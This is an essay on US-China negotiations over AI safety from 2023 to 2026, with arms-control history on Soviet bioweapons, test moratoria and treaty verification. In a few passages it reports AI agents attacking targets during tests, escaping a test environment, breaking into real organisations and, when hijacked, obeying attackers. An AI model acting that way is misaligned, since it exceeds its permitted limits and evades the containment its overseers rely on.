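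In his essay, Amodei proposed that laboratories let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to do so whatever others did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators with real access could see which tests a company had run and what it did about the failures. Whether this would reassure anyone in Beijing depends on who chooses the evaluators and whether they may publish their findings. A Chinese official would still have to take an American's word if the evaluators were Americans who reported only to the company.

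### Excusing at home what one condemns abroad

Each side applies some tests only to the other. The clearest example is the Chinese commerce ministry, which demanded evidence but gave none for its own counter-accusation. On the American side, Lutnick treated DeepSeek's weakness in simulated attacks as a reason to avoid all foreign AI. The following year, American models broke into real organisations, and the White House responded with a voluntary accord. A hijacked agent obeys an attacker, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked someone during a test, which seems no less serious.

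People also keep citing old evidence when it suits them. In June 2026 the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2026) argued that Chinese AI systems pose concrete threats, and repeated that agents based on DeepSeek are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. That figure came from a hijacking test of 2025 models. DeepSeek had released V4 by then, but CAISI's evaluation of V4 did not repeat the test, so it did not show whether the problem had improved. An American company that had replaced its model would probably expect critics to test the new one.

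The Chinese and American excuses are also similar. Several people told the Asia Society that American chip restrictions make Chinese AI less safe because they leave laboratories with less computing power for testing. Anthropic will not promise to pause unless it has a clear lead. Both sides imply that they would be more careful if their rivals were weaker or more generous, and both could be right about the pressure they are under. But a shortage of computing power would not explain a Chinese company's failure to publish the results of tests it has already run, because publishing them takes almost no computing power.

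But some unequal treatment is reasonable. Suppose that 40 of every 100 American laboratories have a serious incident in a given year and half of those disclose it, while 40 of every 100 Chinese laboratories have one and a tenth of those disclose it. (These figures are invented.) Then 80 American laboratories stay silent, and 20 of them, or 25%, are hiding an incident. 96 Chinese laboratories stay silent, and 36 of them, or 38%, are hiding one. If Colville is right about disclosure, a listener who considers the two kinds of laboratory equally dangerous should still be more suspicious when a Chinese laboratory reports no incidents than when an American one does.

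By the same reasoning, listeners should be less worried by bad news from a country that discloses more. Reports of rogue agents come mostly from American companies, but some of the difference must be due to candour, so simply counting reports would exaggerate the danger of American AI relative to Chinese AI. Chinese commentators who cite the American incidents as proof of recklessness are punishing the disclosure that Liu Chong asks for, and laboratories in both countries may disclose less as a result.

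A Chinese listener also has sound reasons to treat American and Chinese claims unequally. Closed American models are harder to check than open-weight Chinese ones. American policy on AI safety reversed within a day in January 2025, and Chinese policy has had no similar reversal. A listener can sensibly give less weight to a promise that may expire at the next election, provided they don't then give full weight to a Chinese promise that contains no commitment that could be broken.

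Unequal treatment becomes hard to defend when it continues after the stated reason for it is gone. For example, an American might discount a Chinese laboratory's claims because it has published no safety tests, then dismiss the tests as propaganda when they appear.

### Good conduct with other causes

Comparing safety claims with later conduct can show that a promise was broken, but it is much less useful for confirming that one was sincere. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. It may have feared misuse, copied Anthropic's handling of Mythos for prestige, followed a hint from a regulator, or lacked the computing power to serve everyone at once. The release would have looked the same from outside in each case. Similarly, the number of Chinese safety papers may have grown because Chinese scientists are more worried, or because Chinese AI research as a whole is growing and safety has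 kept its share.

Timing helps a little in judging motive. A laboratory that holds back a model before anything has gone wrong, while its rivals are releasing theirs, is less likely to be protecting itself than one that pauses after a break-in. Conduct against the speaker's interest helps for the same reason, so the Chinese tests that found Chinese coding models deficient and CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's model was cheap are better evidence than most speeches. But outsiders can misjudge where that interest lies, since a testing institute may win a larger budget by publishing a weakness.

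Outsiders also see only the conduct that someone chose to reveal or failed to hide. A Chinese or American company that quietly cancelled a dangerous model would get no credit for it.

When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, a reader in Beijing would have been right to conclude that the company had become less likely to pause, but would have learned much less about whether it had meant the pledge when it made it. Critics could reasonably say that the company had put competition first. But a company that never meant to keep the pledge could have left it on its website and kept the reputational benefit. Anthropic may have removed it because it expected to face the choice soon and did not want to be caught breaking its word.

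## Negotiations from 2023 to 2026: what distrust did to AI talks

People watching a rival from outside can seldom tell why it behaves well. Negotiators can learn a little more, because they can make an offer and see how the rival responds. American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI at at least five summits since November 2023, but their governments appear to have held only one official meeting devoted to it.

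### From Woodside to Lima

In November 2023, the month China signed the Bletchley Declaration, Xi Jinping met President Biden in Woodside, California. They went further than the declaration by authorising AI talks between their governments. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting a "red phone" for AI emergencies.

The talks opened in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told a newspaper that a large American delegation had arrived with high hopes. The Chinese delegates treated the danger of runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. This fits Jake Sullivan's remark that Beijing sees American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap".

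The Americans had given the Chinese some grounds for distrust. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author takes part in unofficial exchanges between the two countries, reports that the American side concentrated on misuse of AI, explicitly including misuse by China. A Chinese diplomat who had come to hear about a shared danger would therefore have heard China treated as a threat.

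Accounts differ on who attended the talks. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) describe American technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign policy officials. According to the Asia Society, both sides relied on generalists. The American leaders came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and the Chinese leaders from the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Both accounts may be partly right, since an official can know a lot about technology policy without ever having tested a model. But the American complaint that China sent the wrong people is weaker if Washington's own testers had no authority at the talks either.

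The Geneva talks led to no second round. Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi nevertheless affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal." The statement is narrower than the deal the Los Angeles Times described, which would keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Under the statement, AI could still sort radar signals or recommend a target, as long as a person made the final decision.

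MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the statement was not a formal agreement, and that neither government made its restraint conditional on the other's. The negotiators only had to settle when and where to announce it. This helps explain how the two governments could succeed in Lima so soon after failing in Geneva. Neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, and each could keep people in charge of its own weapons without having to believe the other.

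### How Mythos restarted the talks

The dialogue ended with the change of president. For most of the next year, official dealings over AI were about chips and computing power, according to Geopolitechs. Academics and retired officials kept meeting in unofficial "Track II" talks, and Kimmel cites a count of twelve such dialogues between China and the West. Participants say these talks build understanding and help prepare for formal ones. American officials are sceptical and allege that China sends spies to the meetings, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), an article carried by ChinaTechNews.

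Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026. On 24 April a Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda when President Trump visited Beijing. The visit took place in May, two years after the Geneva talks, and the two leaders agreed to start a new dialogue between their governments.

A company's warning was followed within seventeen days by something that years of assurances had not produced. Assurances are meant to persuade a government that its rival means well. Mythos was no evidence of that, but it changed how much each government thought it could lose. A government can want even a hostile rival to secure its best hacking model, because a criminal gang that stole the model could attack both countries. Bessent's stated aim of keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors" depends on that shared danger and requires little trust in Beijing.

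Fear of AI is only one explanation. Geopolitechs suggests a competitive motive, because American companies would slow down and Chinese ones would catch up if Washington started reviewing models like Mythos before release and Beijing did not. Some of the alarm in China was also about falling behind rather than about what Mythos might do. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the Geneva talks, told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair."

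The alarm also produced new barriers. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the American government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version with more safeguards. It later lifted the controls on Fable but kept Mythos restricted to approved American users. A Chinese official could reasonably have concluded that the order was motivated as much by fear of China as by fear of AI.

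The alarm also did not settle what the two governments would discuss, or when. The Asia Society noted that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. American officials wanted at least one round of dedicated AI talks before Xi's visit in September, and a joint working group with technical expertise and authority to negotiate. The dedicated round did not happen, and after many delays the two sides discussed AI during trade talks between Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

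### One dialogue with two names

Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI as it was and added, "That is China's position also." But at the White House, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Xinhua's account of the talks, carried by 第一财经's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), he also urged each country to develop its strengths and not to guard against the other.

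The summit produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue."

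The disagreement between the United States and China over whether they had agreed on the name "super intelligence" matters more than the name itself. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides would use the term. The Chinese text published the next day did not use it. China still welcomed the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

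Neither government defined an incident or said what it would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Voice of America that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a higher bar, such as an accidental cyber attack that shut down a hospital. Triolo added that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. China already requires this, but the United States has no comprehensive federal rule.

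It is also unclear whether the channel is operating yet. Kevin Rudd, global president of the Asia Society, said he understood that it already was, according to 水母网's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese website's copy of a report by the state broadcaster CCTV. But in mid-November the news agency AFP still described the hotline as an idea that Trump and Xi would try to advance, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Rudd may have meant some preliminary contact.

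Even with a working hotline, each government would still have reason to discount the other's claim that an intrusion was accidental, because a deliberate attacker would say the same thing. AFP quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government could assure the other that an intrusion by its AI agents was not a deliberate attack.

A government's message that an intrusion was an accident could be more believable if it came before the victim noticed the intrusion. Suppose, using invented figures, that of 100 intrusions by one country's AI agents into the other's systems, 60 are accidents and 40 are attacks. If the government responds only after the victim complains, it might claim an accident in all 60 accidental cases and in 36 of the 40 attacks. The claim would raise the probability the victim assigns to an accident only from 0.60 to 0.63. Now suppose the government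 calls before the victim notices in 30 of the accidents but only 2 of the attacks, because an attacker rarely wants to reveal an attack that is still working. An early call should then raise the probability to 0.94. The channel would therefore be most useful for early notice, which requires laboratories to tell their governments quickly.

A crisis line also depends on the other side answering. In 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line. Kimmel recalls that the Chinese military did not connect the call, and he fears the same could happen with AI.

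### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent set out American expectations on 10 November in a speech in New York. He wanted the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command." He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

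Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he counted this among the trip's main achievements.

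VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both Bessent's version and Xinhua's. In Xinhua's, Xi spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, but the quoted words do not mention the military. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal limits on AI. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said that they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*).

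These accounts are compatible, and leaders often agree on something in conversation before officials draft it. The two governments also agreed to prepare an action plan for "constructive strategic stability," which could still include AI, according to 聯合新聞網's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*. But they put other promises in writing during the same trip. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought," as Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) notes. The declaration was easier to sign because it reused an old formula.

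Udinmwen (2026) found in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later neither side had explained how the military agreement would work. Bessent's word "involved" could mean that an officer chooses the target or merely approves a machine's recommendation. A CCTV report carried by 水母网 describes a case, first reported by CNN, in which an American intelligence analyst's chatbot misidentified the cargo of an ordinary merchant ship. US forces thought the ship was carrying nuclear material and prepared to board it. An officer then checked the report and found that AI had helped to write it. People were involved throughout, but the officer's check prevented the boarding, and Bessent's wording would not require such a check. CCTV has an interest in embarrassing the American military, but a Chinese force could make the same mistake.

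The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen may count as the exchange both governments had promised for November. Nobody seems to have reported a full round, with delegations meeting separately to discuss AI as they did in Geneva, by the end of that month.

### Chips for safety

Linkage means making agreement on one issue depend on concessions on another. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, China has often asked the United States to ease its chip controls as a condition for talking about AI. This suggests a trade in which China would accept limits on its most dangerous models in return for better chips.

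The trade makes some sense. Many Chinese officials suspect that safety talks are a pretext for holding China back, and an American offer to relax the controls would be credible evidence against that because the United States would be giving up something it values. The offer would also give Beijing a reason to accept limits it might not otherwise want.

There are still good reasons to reject it. The United States could not take the chips back if China broke its word. Delivering them in batches would reduce that risk, but every batch would still add to the computing power available for building dangerous models. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose any bargain of this kind, including one that would exchange more powerful chips for limits on China's open-source models. They are equally opposed to using safety talks to hold back Chinese AI. Chris McGuire, who wants tighter export controls, would also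 keep the controls out of the talks, and he does not think tightening them rules out cooperation on safety. People who disagree about how to treat China can therefore agree to separate the two subjects. For a Chinese negotiator, however, separation means discussing safety while the controls stay in place.

China may also want the trade less than it did. An adviser to the Chinese government says Beijing may no longer feel the need to link the subjects, because Chinese laboratories have released a series of impressive models since April 2026. Bessent said in November that China was placing few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it could buy under licence. He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips.

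The Shenzhen summit was a rough test. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Xi still discussed AI with Trump, but he was hosting a summit of many countries and had much else to settle with Washington, so he may have put up with the restrictions for those reasons.

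AI talks remain tied to other disputes. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change. A similar quarrel could end the AI talks, even if both governments find them useful. Putting the talks under Bessent, who also leads the trade negotiations, has given them a powerful sponsor but made it easier for a tariff dispute to interrupt them.

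### Separate clubs

The United States held a meeting of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, the same month as the Lima statement, and did not invite China. The network launched there was meant to share research and develop common ways of testing advanced models.

China had no obvious institute to send, because its own association did not exist until the following February. But MacCarthy and Schonander note that the network also admitted "similar government offices," and the organisers could probably have found a Chinese one. The Asia Society finds that American officials, including those from the testing body CAISI, have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety experts even at international meetings both attended.

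This exclusion makes later suspicion harder to resolve. Specialists who had tested the same model together could at least say whether the other side's methods were sound. Without that experience, they have to judge each other partly by nationality. The United States has also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of China's main sources of testing expertise, on a trade blacklist, which would make inviting the academy awkward.

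In July 2026 China and 28 other countries formed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Being left out of American-led groups gave China a better argument for the organisation, but was probably not the only reason for it. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese analysts worry that an arrangement between Washington and Beijing alone would weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries. China might therefore have wanted its own organisation even if it had been given a seat in San Francisco.

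### What the agreements would cost

Governments that distrust each other can still reach some agreements. Distrust is less of an obstacle when a government would lose little if it kept its word and the other side did not.

| Agreement | What it asks of each government | What a government risks by keeping it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on AI (Woodside, 2023; Beijing, 2026) | Officials' time | Very little |
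| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Lima, 2024) | A restraint that it already wanted | Very little |
| Incident channel (Washington, 2026) | News of accidents involving its own AI | Embarrassment, and possibly some secrets |
| Human involvement in military decisions (Shenzhen, 2026, as Bessent reported it) | People taking part in decisions made by military AI | Slower forces than an enemy whose machines decide alone |

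The last agreement would require the most trust, and it is the only one in the table without a written text. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to act faster than its enemies. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy in early 2026 for an "AI-first" force, so neither military would readily give up speed. Distrust would produce this result, but the missing text may instead reflect haste, and a handful of agreements is too few to establish a pattern.

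### Other reasons for slow progress

The Asia Society offers a less dramatic explanation, the "expertise-authority gap." In both countries, the people who know how to evaluate advanced models have little power, and decision-makers lack that knowledge. CAISI can test an American model but cannot stop its release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head four days after he started because he had worked for Anthropic. China's Foreign Ministry can negotiate principles but cannot direct the security services, the military or the economic planners. The Asia Society argues that when leaders endorse talks under these conditions, they create a channel but not a lasting process.

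This is consistent with what happened after May 2026, when both leaders wanted a dialogue but their officials failed to hold a dedicated round of talks. Seth Center, who led the American side in Geneva, likewise complains that China's "scripted" diplomacy does not suit a subject as new and fluid as AI.

But governments can create joint bodies when they want them. In the same period, Trump and Xi agreed to a Board of Trade to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. They created no equivalent for AI. Trade officials' decades of practice explain some of the difference. Bureaucracy also does not explain why the leaders made no simple promises, such as not to use AI to attack each other's hospitals. They could make that promise without a testing agency, though neither could be sure the other would keep it.

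A second possibility is that the two governments wanted different things. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese regarded extreme risks as abstract and not very relevant to how they were using AI. If so, the Geneva talks would have disappointed the Americans even if the two sides had trusted each other completely. The difference narrowed in 2026. Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, said that models should not improve themselves continuously without human involvement. A Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" after OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment. Official talks resumed as these concerns grew, so the governments' interests do seem to matter.

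Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six people involved in Track II or AI safety work, to rate twelve topics by how valuable cooperation would be and how likely talks were to be productive. Both groups thought cooperation on the topics valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks, nuclear risk and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. This suggests that people who have negotiated with China expect obstacles even where interests overlap. The sample is very small, Kimmel drew it largely from his own contacts, and the former officials were all American.

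The wish to win is harder to set aside. In June 2026 Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins." Leaders who believe this are close to the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which racing is the better choice even against a rival they trust.

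China has long resisted negotiating with the United States in areas where it feels behind, while American officials feel safer talking when they are ahead. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to allow discussions. The two governments should therefore rarely be willing to talk at the same time, unless they see the gap differently. That may be what happened in 2026, when Washington thought it was winning and Beijing thought it was catching up. But McGuire observes that China's belief that it can catch up also makes cooperation harder. He told a panel that September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

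Neither government has offered to limit its own AI development, probably more because each wants to win than because each distrusts the other. Distrust better explains the exclusion of Chinese experts and the Chinese reading of American safety proposals as traps.

### Acting in parallel

MacCarthy and Schonander want to avoid most of these obstacles by not negotiating at all. They borrow Matt Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action. Each government would test models and adopt safeguards for its own reasons, without waiting for the other to adopt them first, and specialists would meet regularly to compare methods. MacCarthy and Schonander see the Lima statement as a possible model for any shared understanding that results.

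McGuire proposes agreements that would place "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. The difference between the two phrases would be enough to worry a Chinese negotiator. If the two countries instead acted in parallel without an agreement, Beijing would not have to sign anything that might turn out to be a trap. There would also be no agreement for a new American president to tear up, which is a common Chinese worry about dealing with Washington.

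But parallel action yields only the precautions a country would take anyway. Suppose the delay from testing is a loss of 1 unit to each country. If a country gains 2 units from its own tests, it will test whatever its rival does. If it gains only 0.5 and its rival gains 1, because an escaped model would mostly harm people abroad, neither country will test on its own. Both would be 0.5 better off if they both tested, but that would require an agreement and some confidence that the other side would keep it. Dangers that cross borders are often like this second case, and they are the main reason for international talks.

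American hawks object even to modest talks. They argue that China has little incentive to concede anything and that long negotiations keep things as they are, which often suits Beijing. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which China wins concessions by saying it is behind. The newspaper adds that Washington now believes the agreement on China's entry into the World Trade Organization put American companies at a disadvantage. Kimmel accepts many of the complaints about China's past conduct but thinks the two countries can still cooperate on dangers that threaten them both. He would leave export controls to economic negotiators and accept that the two sides will never agree on censorship.

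Delay helps China only if the United States holds back measures against it while the talks continue, and so far there is little sign of that. American security agencies accused Chinese laboratories of theft about two weeks before Xi arrived in Washington, and the Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Washington might have done more without the talks.

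## Arms control history: when discounting a rival's word was right and when it was wrong

AI talks between the United States and China are too recent for anyone to know whether either side was right to doubt the other. Arms control has a longer record, which includes opened archives, defectors' accounts and inspectors' published findings. It shows that governments have sometimes believed a rival that was lying and sometimes disbelieved one that was telling the truth.

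### A treaty without inspectors

The United States announced in November 1969 that it was giving up biological weapons, and soon destroyed its stocks. Britain proposed a treaty banning them worldwide, with on-site inspections. The Soviet Union opposed the treaty until 1971, then agreed with the United States on a final text that dropped the inspections. Both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

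A few months earlier, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme, Leitenberg told the US Congress in 2014 (*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities, some under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Seven or eight of the plants could together have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

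Washington may not have signed the treaty out of trust. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, so it had little to lose even if Moscow cheated. The lack of inspections mattered more once Americans grew suspicious. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory but had no right to inspect it. President Boris Yeltsin eventually admitted they were right, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

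In 1989 a Soviet laboratory director defected to Britain and described the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Leitenberg says Politburo documents prove he knew about it.

Yeltsin's government confessed in 1992, and American officials told reporters they were convinced that he was sincere about ending the programme, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). He may have been, but he left the same military officials in place, and Russian negotiators dragged out the talks on access to military laboratories until the talks collapsed in 1996. Three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified. American officials needed to consider whether Yeltsin could make his own military obey, as well as whether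 he was sincere.

The Soviet weapons could have reached Alaska but not the rest of the United States, so Europe and China bore most of the military risk of being deceived.

The United States also undermined its own true statement that it had given up biological weapons. After 1969 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence, falsely, that the American programme was secretly continuing. The campaign may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Leitenberg later concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the campaign had not affected the Soviet decision to cheat. Even so, a Soviet analyst who doubted the American renunciation would have had evidence from American agencies to support his doubts.

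### A moratorium that was both propaganda and real

In the summer of 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. Time magazine wrote that the Reagan administration treated the offer as "a mere propaganda ploy." Reagan said the United States was behind in some weapons and had to catch up first, and he invited Soviet observers to watch a test in Nevada (NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet*). When Gorbachev extended the moratorium a year later, analysts at the US government's foreign broadcast monitoring service thought he was mainly trying to appeal to Reagan's Western critics (FBIS (1986)).

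The sceptics had a point, because a country gives up less by pausing its tests if it tests heavily before and after the pause. The moratorium lasted nineteen months, yet the Soviet Union carried out 61 underground explosions from 1984 to 1987, compared with 62 by the United States, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993).

Gorbachev became more persuasive when he offered to admit inspectors. In December 1985 he wrote to Reagan that American inspectors would be welcome if the United States joined the moratorium on nuclear testing, and Time reported that the administration suddenly began to listen. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up earthquake-monitoring stations near each country's main test site. Cochran (1987) reports in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy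 of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that the NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. American and Soviet scientists had the first station running on 9 July, and by the end of August they had three, each about 200 kilometres from the Soviet site in Kazakhstan.

On the same 9 July, Soviet leaders formally approved the project and told the party's propaganda department to promote it. The CPSU Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) called for a television report with interviews with the American scientists. So the American analysts were right about the propaganda, but the pause in testing was real. Before he left, one of the seismologists chosen for the project said he strongly suspected that the Soviets had motives other than science, but thought the experiments were valuable anyway (Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts*).

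After the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, its officers sealed the stations' instruments around the time of each test, and delays in restarting them kept the stations off about half the time. Cochran thought this tolerable because the stations' purpose was to show that nobody could test in secret, and Moscow now had to warn the Americans before each test. He was angrier with his own government, which would not let Soviet seismologists visit the planned stations in Nevada unless they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of the measuring method that Reagan preferred.

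Even with more instruments, some doubts took time to resolve. On 1 August 1986, during the moratorium, the ground shook near another Soviet test site, in an Arctic area that has few earthquakes. Readings from nearby stations were not enough to identify the cause, but readings from more distant stations later showed that it was an earthquake, Smith reported in *Geosciences*.

Washington's quick refusal in 1985 gave Moscow a public relations advantage, which Time's *Disarming Tiff* noted within weeks. It is less clear whether the refusal also prevented an early test ban. The American government doubted that it could detect violations, but it also argued that some testing was necessary (Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union*). Van der Vink and Paine think the unwillingness to stop testing was the main obstacle, in which case even perfect evidence of Soviet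 honesty would have changed little.

### A false alarm about Soviet cheating

A technical choice can make an honest rival look dishonest. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. From 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine trace these accusations to a mistake in estimating the size of explosions.

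Seismologists measure the magnitude *M* of the waves from an explosion and work back to its yield *q*, in kilotons, with an equation of this form:

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction

The constants *A* and *B* come from explosions of known size, mostly in Nevada. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan does. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore looks bigger than one of the same size in Nevada unless the analyst corrects for the difference.

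The error can be large. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the Nevada formula put it at 300 kilotons, 3.75 times too high. In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed that Soviet tests needed a correction, but they chose one about half as large as the data suggested, because they did not want to underestimate a Soviet test. On a logarithmic scale, half a correction leaves an overestimate equal to the square root of the original error. With the Alaskan figure, that is about 1.9, so a lawful 80-kiloton test would appear to be about 155 kilotons. (The Soviet site need not have matched Alaska exactly.)

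Officials also misunderstood the uncertainty in the measurements. They warned Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons could really have been 300. But a 300-kiloton explosion had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less, and the same chance of measuring 600 or more, so a government planning to cheat could not count on the error being in its favour.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly measured the yield of an American nuclear test in Nevada. Reagan's preferred instrument, a cable that the shock wave crushes, gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have meant that the United States had exceeded the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic instruments had measured 140 kilotons and that the Americans had kept within the limit.

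Paine worked for the NRDC, which wanted a complete test ban, so he had an interest in this argument. But the Bush administration stopped repeating the charge in its 1990 report, and the Senate approved the treaty that September, sixteen years after its signing. The reviewers' caution had seemed safe because it reduced the risk of missing a violation, but it also increased the risk of a false accusation. The same is true when someone tests a rival's AI models and resolves each doubt against the developer.

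### What leaders and intelligence analysts looked at

Americans who had dismissed Gorbachev's arms offers as propaganda were wrong about the one that led to the INF Treaty. He and Reagan signed it in December 1987, banning all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each side sent inspectors to the other's bases and posted some outside a missile factory.

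*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by Keren Yarhi-Milo, helps explain why some officials changed their minds about a rival sooner than others. It draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to show which signals the Carter and Reagan administrations relied on to judge the Soviet Union, and which the British government relied on to judge Nazi Germany.

Political leaders judged Soviet aims by their personal impressions and by some actions that were hard for Gorbachev to take. His acceptance of American terms for the INF Treaty helped shift Reagan's view in 1987. The withdrawal from Afghanistan and the domestic reforms proposed in 1988 then persuaded Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz that Soviet aims had changed. Reagan also gave weight to things that were easy for Gorbachev, such as exit permits for people on lists Reagan had given him, and the friendly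 feeling between them after four summits. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had much less contact with Soviet leaders and started out more hawkish. He agreed that Gorbachev had given Reagan exactly the treaty he wanted, but did not consider it evidence of peaceful aims.

Intelligence agencies judged Soviet aims mainly by military strength, which they had the most practice measuring. American agencies described Gorbachev's arms control offers as propaganda in their estimates, and did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan and Shultz did. Part of their reasoning was circular, since they used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces, then used those estimates to infer intentions. The delay did limited harm because Reagan and Shultz mostly trusted their own impressions.

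Trusting one's own impressions can also go badly wrong. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain wrote that he seemed a man who "could be relied upon when he had given his word." Some of his colleagues thought Hitler's broken promises were better evidence. The British also misjudged Germany when they counted weapons. In April 1938 their military chiefs estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942.

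Yarhi-Milo does not judge who was right, but the biological weapons case helps answer that question. Within three years of signing the INF Treaty, Gorbachev was lying to American and British leaders about germ warfare laboratories that inspectors could not enter, though he was honest about the missiles, which they could count. An American who judged him simply trustworthy or untrustworthy would have been wrong about either the missiles or the laboratories. Similarly, a Chinese or American leader's sincerity about keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons may be only weak evidence of what he would say about a secret AI project.

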